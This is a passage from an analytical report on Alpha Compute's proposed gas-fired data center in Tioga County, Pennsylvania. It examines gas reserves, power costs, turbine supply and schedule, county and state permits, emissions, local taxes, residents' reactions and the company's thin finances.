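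A company can recover much less gas than the rock holds. If the Tioga County wells recovered 30% of the gas under the property in ten years, the rock would have to hold about 560 Bcf to yield 169 Bcf. That is 200 Bcf per square mile, while estimates for productive parts of the Marcellus more often fall between about 50 and 150. At 150 Bcf per square mile, the wells would have to recover 40% within the decade. Extending the laterals under neighboring land would help by reaching more gas. More wells on the same acres would help much less, because they would draw on the same gas.

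Contingent resources are a narrower class. They consist of gas in a known deposit that a company could recover with existing methods once it has what is still missing, such as a permit, money or a firm decision to drill. If no well has yet shown that the deposit exists, the industry calls the recoverable gas a prospective resource.

Reserves are the gas that a company can expect to recover profitably through a defined project that it intends to carry out. Engineers classify them by how certain recovery is. When they use probabilities, there is at least a 90% chance that the gas recovered will reach the estimate for proved reserves, and at least a 50% chance that it will reach the estimate for proved plus probable reserves. Banks that lend against gas generally rely on proved reserves and give the most weight to wells that are already producing.

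The company has not said which class its evaluation belongs to. The gas can't count as Alpha Compute's reserves while the company has only an option to buy it and has not arranged the money or permits to drill. Nearby wells show that the Marcellus contains gas in Tioga County, so "contingent resources" is probably the most favorable label possible. An evaluator with only regional maps might choose a less favorable one.

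Buying the rights and financing a drilling plan would remove two obstacles, but the slow drilling schedule that suits a data center would still count against the company. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a company can generally include undrilled locations in its proved reserves only if it has adopted a plan to drill them within five years. In the staged example above, the company would drill two or three of the twelve wells after that, so a lender might give it no credit for their gas.

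## What the power would cost, and when it could start

The evaluation that found ten years of gas under the Tioga County site also estimated the "all-in delivered cost" of the power at about 5.85 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the announcement text in BIC Magazine. At that rate, running 200 MW all year would cost about $102 million, or $1.02 billion over ten years. The company says commercial and industrial customers in PJM's region pay 8 to 10 cents, which would bring the annual cost to between $140 million and $175 million. By the company's figures, the saving would be $38 million to $73 million a year.

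The 5.85 cents covers the capital and operating costs of drilling, gathering (piping the gas from the wells to the plant) and simple-cycle generation. The announcement doesn't list the $55 million purchase price, spare turbines or a pipeline connection among those costs. A utility customer's rate covers a grid that keeps delivering power when a plant fails, so the comparison is fair only if the campus's figure includes the cost of equally reliable backup.

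### Rebuilding the figure

The company has not published the costs behind the 5.85 cents. The estimate below uses typical values for 2025 and 2026, and other reasonable values would give a different answer.

Large Marcellus producers have been drilling wells for roughly $800 to $1,000 per foot of lateral. A newcomer drilling only twelve wells would probably pay at least the top of that range, so the estimate uses $1,000, or $13 million a well, plus $20 million for pads, pipes and gas treatment. It assumes the turbines cost $1,500 per kilowatt, including installation. The cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and investors require, is 10%. Equal annual payments over ten years cover both that return and the original outlay, as with a mortgage.

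| Cost | Assumption | Per year (millions) | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Turbines | 200 MW at $1,500 per kilowatt | $48.8 | 2.79 |
| Wells and gathering pipes | $176 million | $28.6 | 1.63 |
| Running the turbines | 0.7 cents per kWh | $12.3 | 0.70 |
| Running the wells | 0.2 cents per kWh | $3.5 | 0.20 |
| Land and gas rights | $47 million at 6%, $8 million at 10% | $7.7 | 0.44 |
| Total | | $100.9 | 5.76 |

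The total is very close to the company's figure, which suggests that 5.85 cents is a plausible cost for a plant with no spare turbines. The match is partly luck, because the total depends on the assumed prices and cost of capital. It would be 4.3 cents with turbines at $1,000 per kilowatt, wells at $800 a foot and capital at 8%, and 7.5 cents with turbines at $2,000, wells at $1,200 and capital at 12%.

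The cost of the power depends much more on the turbines than on the wells. An extra $500 per kilowatt for turbines adds 0.9 cents, while an extra $200 per foot for drilling adds only 0.3. Fortune reported that Homer City, the gas-fired campus planned in western Pennsylvania, would cost $10 billion for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $2,200 per kilowatt. That appears to cover the site and the power plant but not the data centers. At that price, Alpha Compute's power would cost 7.1 cents. Homer City's seven turbines must reuse their exhaust heat, since they could hardly produce 4.5 gigawatts otherwise, and the extra equipment raises the cost. But a small plant usually pays more per kilowatt for its turbines than a large one.

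The cost of capital matters about as much. Raising it from 10% to 15% adds a cent, and 15% would not be surprising for a very small company with no record in drilling or power generation. The sellers' 6% loan barely helps, because it covers only the land and gas rights.

The campus would also have to use nearly all the power. If it averaged 80% of 200 MW, the cost of the same wells and turbines would be spread over fewer kilowatt-hours, and each would cost about 7 cents. Drilling in stages would delay some of the spending, but covering the full load for ten years would probably take more than twelve wells, so these two adjustments roughly offset each other. Spreading the turbines' cost over twenty years would lower the total to about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the campus would then need fuel for a second decade.

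### What it costs to keep the computers on

A plant with exactly 200 MW of turbines can't supply 200 MW all year, because turbines need maintenance and sometimes break down. Suppose the plant has four 50 MW units, each available 95% of the time, and their outages are unrelated. At least one unit would be out for a total of about 68 days a year.

| 50 MW turbines | Hours a year below 200 MW | Power cost (cents per kWh) |
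|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1,625 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 198 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 7.9 |

Two spares are a common choice for an isolated plant because they cover one turbine failing while another is down for maintenance. At 7.2 cents, the campus's power would still cost less than at the company's PJM rates, but the saving would shrink to between $15 million and $50 million a year. With three spares, the saving against the 8-cent rate would nearly disappear.

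Some customers could manage with fewer spare turbines. If one of four turbines stops, the plant still has 150 MW, and an operator training an AI model can pause part of the work and resume it later. A government agency running a live service on the chips could tolerate less interruption. The campus would also need batteries to cover the seconds or minutes before another turbine takes over. According to the company's August market update, carried by Webull, the site is intended for high-density, liquid-cooled computing. Liquid-cooled chips at that density can overheat very quickly if the cooling pumps lose power.

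A frozen wellhead or a fault in the gathering pipes could shut down all seven turbines at once, including the spares. A connection to one of the interstate pipelines beside the property would supply gas during such a failure, provided the company paid for firm service. Stored liquefied natural gas could cover a short interruption, but one day's fuel at full load would fill about 55 road tankers.

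The nearby 115-kilovolt power line could in principle cover both kinds of failure, but such lines typically carry about 100 to 200 MW, and this one already serves other customers. The utility might have to strengthen it before promising the full 200 MW, and it would charge for keeping that power available even in months when the campus drew nothing. At an assumed $5 per kilowatt per month, the charge would be $12 million a year, about the cost of one spare turbine. The company would also have to go through the connection process it hoped to avoid, and its statement that the campus would place "no new draw" on the grid would no longer be quite true.

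A sensible design would probably combine one or two spare turbines with a firm pipeline contract, and treat the power line as a later improvement. Its power would cost more than 5.85 cents, but lenders and customers would have much less reason to worry about outages.

### Drilling for gas or buying it

At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, each dollar per million Btu in the price of gas adds one cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. The next table compares bought gas with gas from the company's own wells, using the earlier assumptions and no spare turbines. The prices for bought gas exclude pipeline charges, which might add a few tenths of a cent.

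| Source of gas | Fuel cost per kWh (cents) | Fuel cost per year (millions) | Total power cost per kWh (cents) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bought at $1 per million Btu | 1.0 | $17.5 | 4.5 |
| Bought at $2 | 2.0 | $35.0 | 5.5 |
| Bought at $3 | 3.0 | $52.6 | 6.5 |
| Own wells | 2.3 | $39.8 | 5.8 |

Gas from the company's own wells would cost the equivalent of about $2.30 per million Btu, including the purchase of the rights. Drilling would pay off only if the delivered price of gas averaged more than that over the ten years. Regional spot prices were near $1 in October 2026, and at that price buying gas instead would save the company about $22 million a year. At $3, owning the wells would save it about $13 million a year.

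Demand from new pipelines and gas-fired data centers could push gas prices up. Owning gas protects the campus from such a rise and from brief price spikes in cold weather. But a long-term fixed-price contract can provide much of the same protection without spending $176 million on wells or risking that they produce less than expected. Capital Power, an established generating company, is relying on purchased gas for its plant at Shamokin Dam in central Pennsylvania. The *2025 PA Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026) from Senator McCormick's office lists a $3 billion commitment there, including $2 billion in purchases of Pennsylvania gas.

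Once the company has paid for the wells, producing the gas costs only about 20 cents per million Btu, so it would use its own gas even if the market price were $1. Until then, it can wait to drill because the gas rights are unleased. It could start the campus on pipeline gas and drill later if prices rose, which would also let the campus open before the wells were finished. However, waiting would weaken the case for paying $55 million now, because a campus running on bought gas needs a pipeline and some flat land but not 1,800 acres of gas rights.

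Even the largest claimed saving on power, $73 million a year, is less than 1% of the roughly $7.6 billion that a 200 MW campus full of chips might cost at Epoch AI's Berwick rate. Opening such a campus a year late could easily cost as much as several years of electricity savings.

### Where the 2027 date comes from

The August announcement gives no start date. CFi.CN's Chinese-language report gives the third quarter of 2027 for the gas-fired power generation, but cites no source and doesn't specify whether all 200 MW would be running by then or only a first part. Confirming what the company promised would require a filing or statement from it, so the date is best treated as a reported target.

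The quarter ends on September 30, 2027, less than ten months after early December 2026. In that time the company would have to complete the purchase, obtain permits, secure turbines, build the plant and data halls, and either drill wells or connect to a pipeline. Some of this work can overlap. For example, a company can order turbines before it has permits if it is willing to risk the deposit. But it can't clear well pads on land it doesn't control, and a plant generally needs its air permit before construction begins.

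The announcement names no turbine manufacturer, model or order, which is the biggest gap in the schedule because turbines have become hard to get. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 08.25.2026* (2026) describes strong demand from data center developers for on-site generators, turbines and engines. Caterpillar, which makes all three, had recently for the first time earned more from engines and turbines than from construction equipment.

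Waiting times vary by manufacturer and by how much a buyer will pay, so the figures below are rough.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Wait after ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 200 MW or more | About four to six years |
| Small turbine, including those based on jet engines | 5 to 60 MW | About one and a half to three years |
| Gas-fueled piston engine | 2 to 20 MW | About one to two and a half years |

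Even without the wait, a single 200 MW turbine would suit this campus badly because it would need a spare of the same size. Several smaller turbines make more sense. They would have to arrive by the end of June 2027 to leave three months for installation and testing. With an eighteen-month wait, Alpha Compute would have had to order them by the end of 2025, more than seven months before it signed the term sheet.

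The next table assumes instead that the parties sign the full purchase agreement in early December and that the company orders small turbines as soon as the purchase closes.

| Step | Time needed | Likely finish |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the purchase | About two months, as in Elk County | February 2027 |
| Permits | Several months to more than a year | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Clearing a pad, drilling and completing the first four wells | Six to nine months after permits | Mid-2028 or later |
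| Turbine delivery | One and a half to three years after ordering | August 2028 to February 2030 |
| Installation and testing | Three to six months after delivery | Late 2028 to summer 2030 |

The wells might be ready before the turbines, so buying pipeline gas would not bring the opening forward much unless the company also got turbines sooner, by renting them, buying used ones or taking over another developer's order. All of these are possible, but turbines are in short supply and sellers would charge more for them, which would push the cost of power further above 5.85 cents.

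Fuel cells are another way to avoid the turbine queue. Aligned Data Centers chose solid oxide fuel cells for its Shippingport campus, and Marcellus Drilling News' *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells for 2 GW Shippingport Data* (2026) reports that the state had scheduled a public hearing on the air permit by early November. Fuel cells typically use less gas per kilowatt-hour than simple-cycle turbines, but they cost more to buy, and Alpha Compute would have to redesign its power plant to use them.

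### How long others have taken

When Homer City's owners announced their project in April 2025, with a realistic 2027 date for first power, they already had a site, a builder (Kiewit) and a plan for seven GE Vernova turbines. Construction was to begin that year. Hydrogen Central's *Homer City Redevelopment and Kiewit Announce Country’s Largest Natural Gas-Powered Data Center* gives 2026 as the expected start of turbine deliveries, and Fortune reported that power could start flowing by 2027.

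A year later, on March 31, 2026, Axios' *Homer City plant will boost local power supply* (2026) reported that workers would start raising the steel frame's vertical beams that week at the 3,200-acre site. If Alpha Compute moved at the same pace from its August 2026 announcement, it would raise its first steel in August 2027, in the middle of the quarter when it was supposed to start operating.

Homer City may have since attracted Amazon as a customer. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 08.11.2026* (2026) links Amazon to one of the country's largest gas plants, which could be Homer City or another project.

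Homer City is more than twenty times the size of Alpha Compute's first stage, and a small plant with factory-built turbines should take less time to build. TECfusions' project is a closer comparison. If Alpha Compute took the nineteen months that Marcellus Drilling News reported for TECfusions, a February 2027 closing would put its first customer in September 2028. Alpha Compute could take longer, because TECfusions began with an existing campus.

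Alpha Compute's schedule for its Elk County site points to a similar date. In November, the company said it would bring 10 MW online there within nine months and expand toward 200 MW within eighteen months, EconoTimes reported. If the Tioga County deal closes in February 2027 and the company meets the same schedule there, the eighteen months would end in August 2028, almost a year after the reported target.

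The first 10 MW in Elk County would run on liquefied natural gas, before the site's own gas is ready. A similar start might be possible in Tioga County in 2027 if the purchase and permits went quickly. Ten megawatts of rented generators would need about three tankers of gas a day and could power a small data hall. This could technically meet the reported date, but it would supply only 5% of the planned power and not test the wells or the 5.85-cent cost.

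## The permits it needs, and what the county would gain and bear

Alpha Compute would still need permission to build or drill on the Tioga County site after buying it. The announcement in BIC Magazine lists reviews by the county, Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) and the Susquehanna River Basin Commission, which controls large water uses in the river's watershed. In August, the company described all of these reviews as still to come.

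Alpha Compute can apply before it owns the land, because Pennsylvania's planning law counts the holder of an option to buy as a landowner. The law also protects a plan already under review from later changes in local rules, which gives the company a reason to file early.

The times below are legal deadlines or typical durations, and they start only when an application is complete.

| Approval | Who decides | Main questions | Time |
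|---|---|---|---|
| Land development plan | County planning commission and commissioners | Layout, noise, water supply, decommissioning | About three to four months |
| Water use | Susquehanna River Basin Commission | Effect on streams and other users | Weeks for a well pad, six months or more for a new source |
| Wetlands and streams | DEP and the Army Corps of Engineers | Whether the project can avoid or replace them | Several months |
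| Earthmoving | DEP or the county conservation district | Erosion and stormwater | Two to six months |
| Gas wells | DEP | Well design, distance from homes and water | 45 days, or 60 with an extension |
| Air emissions | DEP | Pollution controls and total emissions | Six months to more than a year |

Most of these reviews can run at the same time, so the total time would probably depend on the air permit. Preparing the studies for the county could also take months.

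The Tioga County Planning Commission's *March 2026 Minutes* (2026) list no data center application, but Alpha Compute announced its plan five months after that. An application would appear in later minutes, in DEP's online permit database (eFACTS) or in the river basin commission's online records.

### What the county can decide

The county commissioners voted 3–0 on December 9, 2025, to adopt a data center ordinance (Tioga County Commissioners, 2025). The planning commission had recommended it with eight votes in favor (Tioga County Planning Commission, *November 2025 Minutes*, 2025). After an April 2026 hearing in Wellsboro, the county seat, WCCS Radio reported that Pennsylvania had virtually no state or local regulations for data centers. The state permits in the table come from older laws that cover any power plant, gas well or large construction site.

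The ordinance regulates how a developer builds a data center, but the county has little say over where. It has no countywide zoning because, according to Tioga County Planning Commission's *Public Comment on Data Center Ordinance* (2025), the idea lacked broad public support when planners explored it. Kevin Connelly, a planning commission member, told the December meeting that the county had no means to stop a data center. State law requires municipalities to allow every lawful land use, according to the *Data Center Ordinance* page of Franklin County, also in Pennsylvania. A county that rejects a plan must identify the rule the plan breaks, and if the county misses its deadline, the plan is generally approved by default.

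According to the December 9 minutes, a township can replace the county's rules with its own, even if the township's are weaker. The county's documents also leave some doubt about who makes the final decision. According to Alpha Compute's announcement, the commissioners give final approval, but the planning commission's presentation lists approving and denying proposals among the commission's own responsibilities.

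Tioga County's *Data Center Ordinance* (2025) limits buildings to 65 feet in height unless the county grants a waiver. Buildings must stand at least 200 feet from property lines and public roads, and 750 feet from existing homes on other land. A campus with a combined footprint above 250,000 square feet also needs a planted buffer 300 feet wide along public roads and near homes.

These distances could take up much of the 80-acre plateau that Alpha Compute has identified for its first buildings. If the plateau were a square with property lines at its edges, the 200-foot setbacks would leave about 49 acres, and 300-foot buffers on every side would leave 37. The loss would be smaller if the company also owned the surrounding land.

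Buildings must also stay 200 feet from any wetland, and the company has found three small ones. Even a tiny wetland in the middle of the plateau would rule out almost three acres for building. The announcement raises the possibility of "permitted relocation", which would require state and probably federal permission to fill a wetland and create a replacement.

Some of the ordinance's wording fits this project badly. It allows on-site gas generation but requires written proof from a "service provider" that the local power supply is adequate, and a campus without a grid connection has no such provider. It calls for "Tier 4" generators, although Tier 4 is a federal emission standard for diesel engines and doesn't cover gas turbines. It also bars exhaust or heat that people can perceive at or beyond the property line, which would be hard for a 200 MW turbine plant to meet if the county applies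 the rule literally.

These look like drafting gaps that the county could interpret sensibly, but an opponent could cite them in court. Commissioner Marc Rice said in December that the board would adopt an amended version in March 2026, so an applicant would need to check the current text.

### What the company has promised

The announcement describes the campus as designed to meet the county's requirements. Most of its promises to neighbors do just that.

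| Promise | County rule |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop cooling | Encouraged, not mandatory |
| 57 dBA at neighboring property lines | Mandatory, as a weighted 24-hour average |
| Shielded lighting | The county's separate lighting ordinance applies |
| Earth-tone, low-reflective buildings | Muted, low-reflective colors mandatory |
| Berms and native plantings | Planted buffers mandatory, with berms beside homes and larger roads |
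| Buffers along streams | Mandatory, at least 100 feet on each side |
| Funded decommissioning plan | Mandatory financial guarantee |
| Barn-style exteriors | Not mandatory; the county encourages an office-like appearance |

The closed-loop cooling and the barns are the main additions. For everything else, neighbors would rely more on the county's enforcement than on the company's goodwill.

The county applies the 57-decibel noise limit to a daily average that adds 5 decibels to evening noise and 10 to noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. For a plant that makes the same noise all day and night, those additions raise the average by 6.7 decibels, so the turbines and cooling fans together could produce only about 50 decibels at the property line.

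Suppose the plant measured 62 decibels at 400 feet. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the level would fall to 50 at about 1,600 feet. The center of a square 80-acre site is about 930 feet from its edge, so the company would need good silencers, noise barriers or much more land.

The decommissioning guarantee must cover the full estimated cost of removing the campus, minus the equipment's salvage value. It can be a bond, a letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company. A bond or letter of credit would still pay if Alpha Compute failed, but a parent guarantee probably wouldn't. The owner has to update the estimate only every ten years, which is as long as the gas supply lasts in the company's evaluation. At the December 9 meeting, Joy Childs, a member of the public, objected that ten years was too long.

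Fines would do little to deter a large operator. The maximum is $5,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation, but the campus would spend about $280,000 a day on power at the company's own rate. A court order to stop the violation would be a more serious threat, and the ordinance lets the county seek legal remedies other than fines.

### Water for cooling and fracking

Closed-loop cooling can still use a lot of water. Liquid circulating past the chips picks up heat, which the campus must release outdoors. Dry coolers do this with fans and use almost no water. Cooling towers evaporate water, and the county's definition of a closed loop allows them. Removing 200 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 1.9 million gallons a day. According to the announcement, the system would recirculate water "instead of withdrawing it", which suggests dry coolers, but the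 announcement doesn't specify them.

Anyone who consumes an average of 20,000 gallons or more a day over 30 days generally needs approval from the river basin commission. Evaporative cooling at full load would consume more than ninety times that amount, while dry coolers might stay below the threshold. The county also requires a water feasibility study if the campus doesn't use a public supply, and it can't approve the project if the study shows harm to nearby wells or streams.

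Shale wells need the basin commission's approval to use any amount of water. Fracking a modern Marcellus well commonly takes about 1,500 to 2,000 gallons per foot of lateral, or 20 million to 26 million gallons for a 13,000-foot lateral. Twelve wells would need roughly 230 million to 310 million gallons. At 5,000 gallons per truck, one well would need about 4,000 to 5,000 loads, so operators often lay temporary water pipes instead.

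Much of the water stays underground. The rest returns salty and contaminated, and the operator has to reuse it or pay for disposal. The county's data center ordinance doesn't cover this wastewater, because drilling is mainly a state matter. The state holds a separate bond for plugging the wells, which is about $10,000 per well for a small operator. The total for twelve wells would be about $120,000, and plugging one deep well can cost that much.

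### Smog and carbon dioxide

Gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs. Pennsylvania belongs to a group of northeastern states with stricter federal smog rules, and a plant in Tioga County counts as a major source if it could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Whether this plant would reach that threshold depends on its pollution controls. The table uses the earlier heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour and assumes the plant generates 200 MW all year.

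| Nitrogen oxides in exhaust (parts per million) | Typical controls | Tons per year |
|---:|---|---:|
| 25 | Basic low-emission burners or water injection | 810 |
| 9 | Better burners | 290 |
| 5 | Burners and a catalyst | 160 |
| 2.5 | Burners and a more effective catalyst | 80 |

The plant would emit 100 tons at about 3.1 parts per million, so it would almost certainly need catalysts to stay below that amount. DEP also counts what the equipment could emit if it ran all year. If the plant had two spare 50 MW turbines, its six units could emit 120 tons at 2.5 parts per million, and the company would have to accept a limit on fuel or operating hours to stay under 100.

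A major source faces a longer review and must match the lowest emission rate that similar plants have achieved. It also has to buy 115 tons of emission cuts from other sources for every 100 tons it emits. A small developer in a hurry would probably accept the limit and pay for the catalysts.

Carbon dioxide would not trigger the same review. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases alone can't make a plant a major source under this kind of permit program. Pennsylvania also puts no price on carbon dioxide emissions, and in November 2025 it abandoned its plan to join a regional carbon market.

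At full load, the turbines would burn 17.5 trillion Btu of gas a year. Burning a million Btu releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the plant would emit 930,000 tonnes a year. That is more than 22 tonnes for each of Tioga County's roughly 41,000 residents, a population calculated from the density and area in the planning commission's presentation. If 1% of the gas leaked before reaching the turbines, it would add roughly the warming effect of another 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, measured over a century.

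The announcement compares the project with Alpha Compute's hydroelectric sites and says it "applies that same standard to a different resource base". That can't be true of carbon emissions, because hydroelectric plants burn no fuel, while these turbines would emit about 0.53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average for PJM's grid has recently been around 0.35 to 0.4 kilograms, so the campus's power would produce more carbon dioxide than the same amount of average grid power in the region.

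### Could the company bury the carbon dioxide?

Alpha Compute would have to capture carbon dioxide before storing it beneath the site, but the announcement doesn't mention any capture equipment. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 3% to 4% of a simple-cycle turbine's exhaust, which is also very hot. A capture plant would have to cool large volumes of exhaust, separate the carbon dioxide with chemicals and compress it. This takes energy, so the company would have to burn more natural gas or supply less power to the computers.

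Capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide would mean injecting about 840,000 tonnes a year. The injection well would need a federal "Class VI" permit, which covers long-term storage of the gas. The US Environmental Protection Agency issues these permits unless a state has taken over the program, and its reviews have often taken two years or more. An applicant must show that the rock can hold the gas, that a sealing layer lies above the rock and that old wells won't let the gas escape. The operator must monitor the site for decades after injection ends, unless regulators approve a shorter period.

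The company would need rights to the pore space wherever the gas spread, which could be well beyond its own land. Under a 2024 Pennsylvania law, pore space belongs to the surface owner unless a deed has separated it. Storage could also conflict with the existing leases on the Utica and deeper rock.

A federal tax credit of $85 per tonne would be worth about $71 million a year at that rate of injection. Capturing carbon dioxide from such dilute exhaust could easily cost more than that. Because the design includes no capture plant, it makes sense to judge the campus on its full emissions.

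### The $33.4 million tax estimate

The announcement includes both the $2.08 billion increase in taxable value and $33.4 million a year in new taxes for the county, municipalities and school district. The $2.08 billion figure appears in slides that chief assessor Joshua Zeyn prepared for the planning commission's meeting on December 10, 2025, eight months before Alpha Compute announced its plan. Zeyn used a hypothetical layout from an unnamed developer. The layout included a gas power plant of the same general type, so it may have been an earlier version of this project, but the slides don't establish that.

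The example had roughly 3.2 million square feet of buildings, or 73 acres under roof. That would nearly cover Alpha Compute's 80-acre plateau, and the county's setbacks wouldn't allow it if the property ended at the plateau's edge. Spread over that floor space, 200 MW is only about 62 watts per square foot, far below what a dense AI data center normally uses. So the estimate seems to describe a much larger campus than the first stage.

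The $2.08 billion works out to exactly $650 per square foot, the value the slides give for data centers in Prince William County, Virginia. The next table applies the combined tax rate implied by the announcement, about 1.6%, to smaller projects. The Pennsylvania county's share is calculated at its 2026 rate of 0.407%.

| Project | Added taxable value | All local taxes per year | County's share |
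|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assessor's example | $2.08 billion | $33.4 million | $8.5 million |
| 1 million square feet at $650 | $650 million | $10.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Assessed at the reported $500 million in further spending | $500 million | $8.0 million | $2.0 million |

A 200-megawatt data center would occupy one million square feet at 200 watts per square foot, which is a reasonable density for this kind of building. Even the $500 million case may be too high, because Pennsylvania generally excludes industrial machinery from property assessments, and turbines would account for much of the spending. The state doesn't tax personal property such as computers either, so billions of dollars' worth of chips might add nothing to the tax base.

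Still, $2.6 million a year would matter to a county with a general fund budget of about $21 million, though the full amount might take some time to arrive. Zeyn told the commissioners' meeting on December 9 that new businesses could receive a five-year tax abatement. If Alpha Compute qualified and its tax rose from zero by 20% of the full bill each year, local governments would give up about $31 million of the $52 million due over five years on a $650 million project.

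The wells would bring in a separate state impact fee, roughly $50,000 per well in the first year and less later. Local governments receive part of it, and Tioga County planned to spend $100,000 of its share on libraries in 2026. The campus would create few permanent jobs, which Commissioner Shane Nickerson put at 25 to 30 per building.

### How residents and officials have responded

Alpha Compute didn't name the county until September 10, 2026, so the available local comments are about data centers in general or earlier proposals. They aren't evidence that local people view its plan favorably.

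About 40 people attended the Tioga County Commissioners' meeting on December 9, 2025. Several praised the data center ordinance, including some who disliked data centers. Danielle Logue called it the most comprehensive ordinance she had ever seen but was "not a fan" of data centers. Joy Cummings worried about noise from a data center that might be built behind her house. Gavin Hermon expected the AI boom to end and leave the county in debt, and Eric Baldwin expected a data center to create few jobs. The minutes record no resident who welcomed a data center.

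People who attend such meetings are often more worried than their neighbors, so this is weak evidence of what most residents think. The same concerns came up the next evening. The Tioga County Planning Commission's *December 2025 Minutes* (2025) list water, electricity, sound, decommissioning and enforcement among the subjects people raised.

Officials have seemed more open to the idea, or at least to the tax revenue it would bring. Zeyn's slides list lower tax rates and better emergency services among the possible benefits. In March 2026, the planning commission discussed a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money or services to the area. The commission wanted school superintendents and other local leaders to take part.

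Secrecy is a common complaint across the state. The Center Square's *Rush to build data centers spawns confusion in Pa. communities, board told* (2026) reports that speakers at the April hearing in Tioga County repeatedly raised unanswered questions. WPSU's *Companies want to develop natural gas-powered data center in northern PA* (2026) covers another gas-powered data center, planned by the energy company UGI and Prime Data Centers. Commenting on that project in May, former state environment secretary David Hess said that developers tended to choose places without zoning, where proposals often caught officials "flat-footed". Alpha Compute has said it will talk with township officials and residents throughout the approval process.

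Opposition elsewhere in Pennsylvania has been more organized. *Pennsylvania's proposed data centers are bringing strangers together in protest* (Bolus, 2026) describes residents joining forces against six proposed data centers in the small community of Archbald. In Union County, commissioners voted 2–1 in early December to conditionally approve a data center developer's land use plan, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Union County commissioners take next step toward data center near Allenwood* (2026). Tioga County could likewise approve Alpha Compute's campus over strong local objections if the plan met the ordinance.

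## Whether the company can pay for it

Alpha Compute's market value was about $5 million in July 2026, a few weeks before it announced the Tioga County plan. The site alone costs eleven times that, and the power plant, buildings and chips would cost far more.

### Three businesses in little more than a year

The company used to be Portage Biotech, which developed cancer treatments until it ran out of money, owing $4 million. Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica executive who became a data-rights campaigner, took over as chief executive in August 2025, with Enzo Villani as executive chairman. They renamed the company AlphaTON Capital and began investing in TON, a cryptocurrency linked to the messaging app Telegram. Kaiser gave this history on the annual earnings call in July 2026, according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026).

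The company also entered AI through Telegram, buying GPUs to run Cocoon, Telegram's network for private AI processing. Cocoon went live in November 2025, and other organizations then began asking for similar services. The company took its present name on April 20, 2026, according to Alpha Compute's *Form 6-K* (2026), a securities filing. On July 10, Alpha Compute (2026) announced that it had wound down the cryptocurrency business and returned its TON holdings.

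It's hard to tell how many people work at Alpha Compute. Stockopedia's *ALP — Alpha Compute Share Price* lists two employees, but it also lists a former chief executive as the current one, so the count may be out of date too. According to Webull, the company said in August that it had finished assembling an executive team for its infrastructure business.

### Cash, losses and the auditor's year-end

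Alpha Compute had almost no revenue in the fiscal year that ended March 31, 2026. Weiss Ratings' *Alpha Compute Corp* shows $48,500 in each of the last two quarters and nothing in the two before. The equal amounts look like one half-year total split in two, since the company reports only twice a year.

The net loss was $38.6 million. Chief financial officer Wes Levitt attributed more than half of it to one-time charges, including losses on digital assets and on an old biotech investment. Without those charges, the company would still have lost many millions of dollars on revenue of about $97,000.

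At the end of March, Alpha Compute had about $700,000 in cash and $13 million in liabilities due within a year. Its annual report (Form 20-F) therefore includes a going-concern warning, which means there was substantial doubt that the company could keep operating without new money. Quartr's *Alpha Compute (ALP) Q2 2026 earnings summary* shows a similar warning for the half-year to September 2025. According to MarketBeat's *Portage Biotech (ALP) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026), the company filed the annual report in mid-July and an amended version on August 5; both are worth checking.

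Cash had recovered to $10.3 million by July 13. Much of the increase came from a customer's advance payment for computing that Alpha Compute still had to supply, and some from selling shares. The Tioga County closing requires $8 million in cash, most of that balance. In November the company completed its $5.5 million purchase in Elk County. If it paid for that out of the July balance, $4.8 million would remain, too little for the Tioga County closing even with no other spending since July.

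Alpha Compute may have raised more money since its last official figures. The next ones should show its finances as of September 30. The company filed the equivalent report last year on January 13, according to Equibles, a site that lists securities filings.

Announced financing totals don't reliably show how much cash is available. Kaiser put the September 2025 financing at about $71 million, but Quartr lists that month's share placement as raising only $3.3 million in cash, plus $32.9 million in cryptocurrency and stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value). The other $35 million or so appears to have been a loan facility.

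### How much it could raise by selling shares

Alpha Compute's stock closed at 22 cents on July 24, when Equibles counted 23.47 million shares. Fidelity later listed 1,549,848 shares, and MarketBeat gave a price of $3.10 on November 12. The number of shares had fallen to about a fifteenth of the July figure, while the price had risen about fourteenfold.

Those changes suggest a reverse split, in which a company replaces a set number of old shares, here apparently fifteen, with one new share. This makes each share worth more without changing the value of the company. The one-for-fifteen ratio is an inference, because a search on December 6, 2026, found no filing that gives it.

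The probable reason is Nasdaq's minimum share price of $1. If a stock closes below $1 for 30 business days in a row, Nasdaq sends the company a notice, and it normally has 180 days to get the price back up. The search did not find the notice itself. Companies usually fix the problem with a reverse split, but a company that falls below $1 again within a year of the split doesn't get another 180 days. In September 2025, Nasdaq also proposed faster delisting for companies that break a listing rule and are worth less than $5 million.

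The two figures from around November give a market value of $4.8 million, which could be too low. The listed share count is almost exactly one-fifteenth of the summer count, so the data services may have left out shares the company issued later. The securities filings would show whether they did.

At $3.10 a share, Alpha Compute would have to sell about 2.6 million new shares to raise $8 million, leaving existing shareholders with only 38% of the company. The price would probably fall during such a large sale, diluting them further. The company has been selling shares gradually on the exchange. Under the short registration form that such programs normally use, US rules let a company this small sell only about a third of the value of its publicly held shares in any twelve months. For Alpha Compute, that would be less than $2 million. It could sell more through a private placement or a longer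 registration, if it found buyers.

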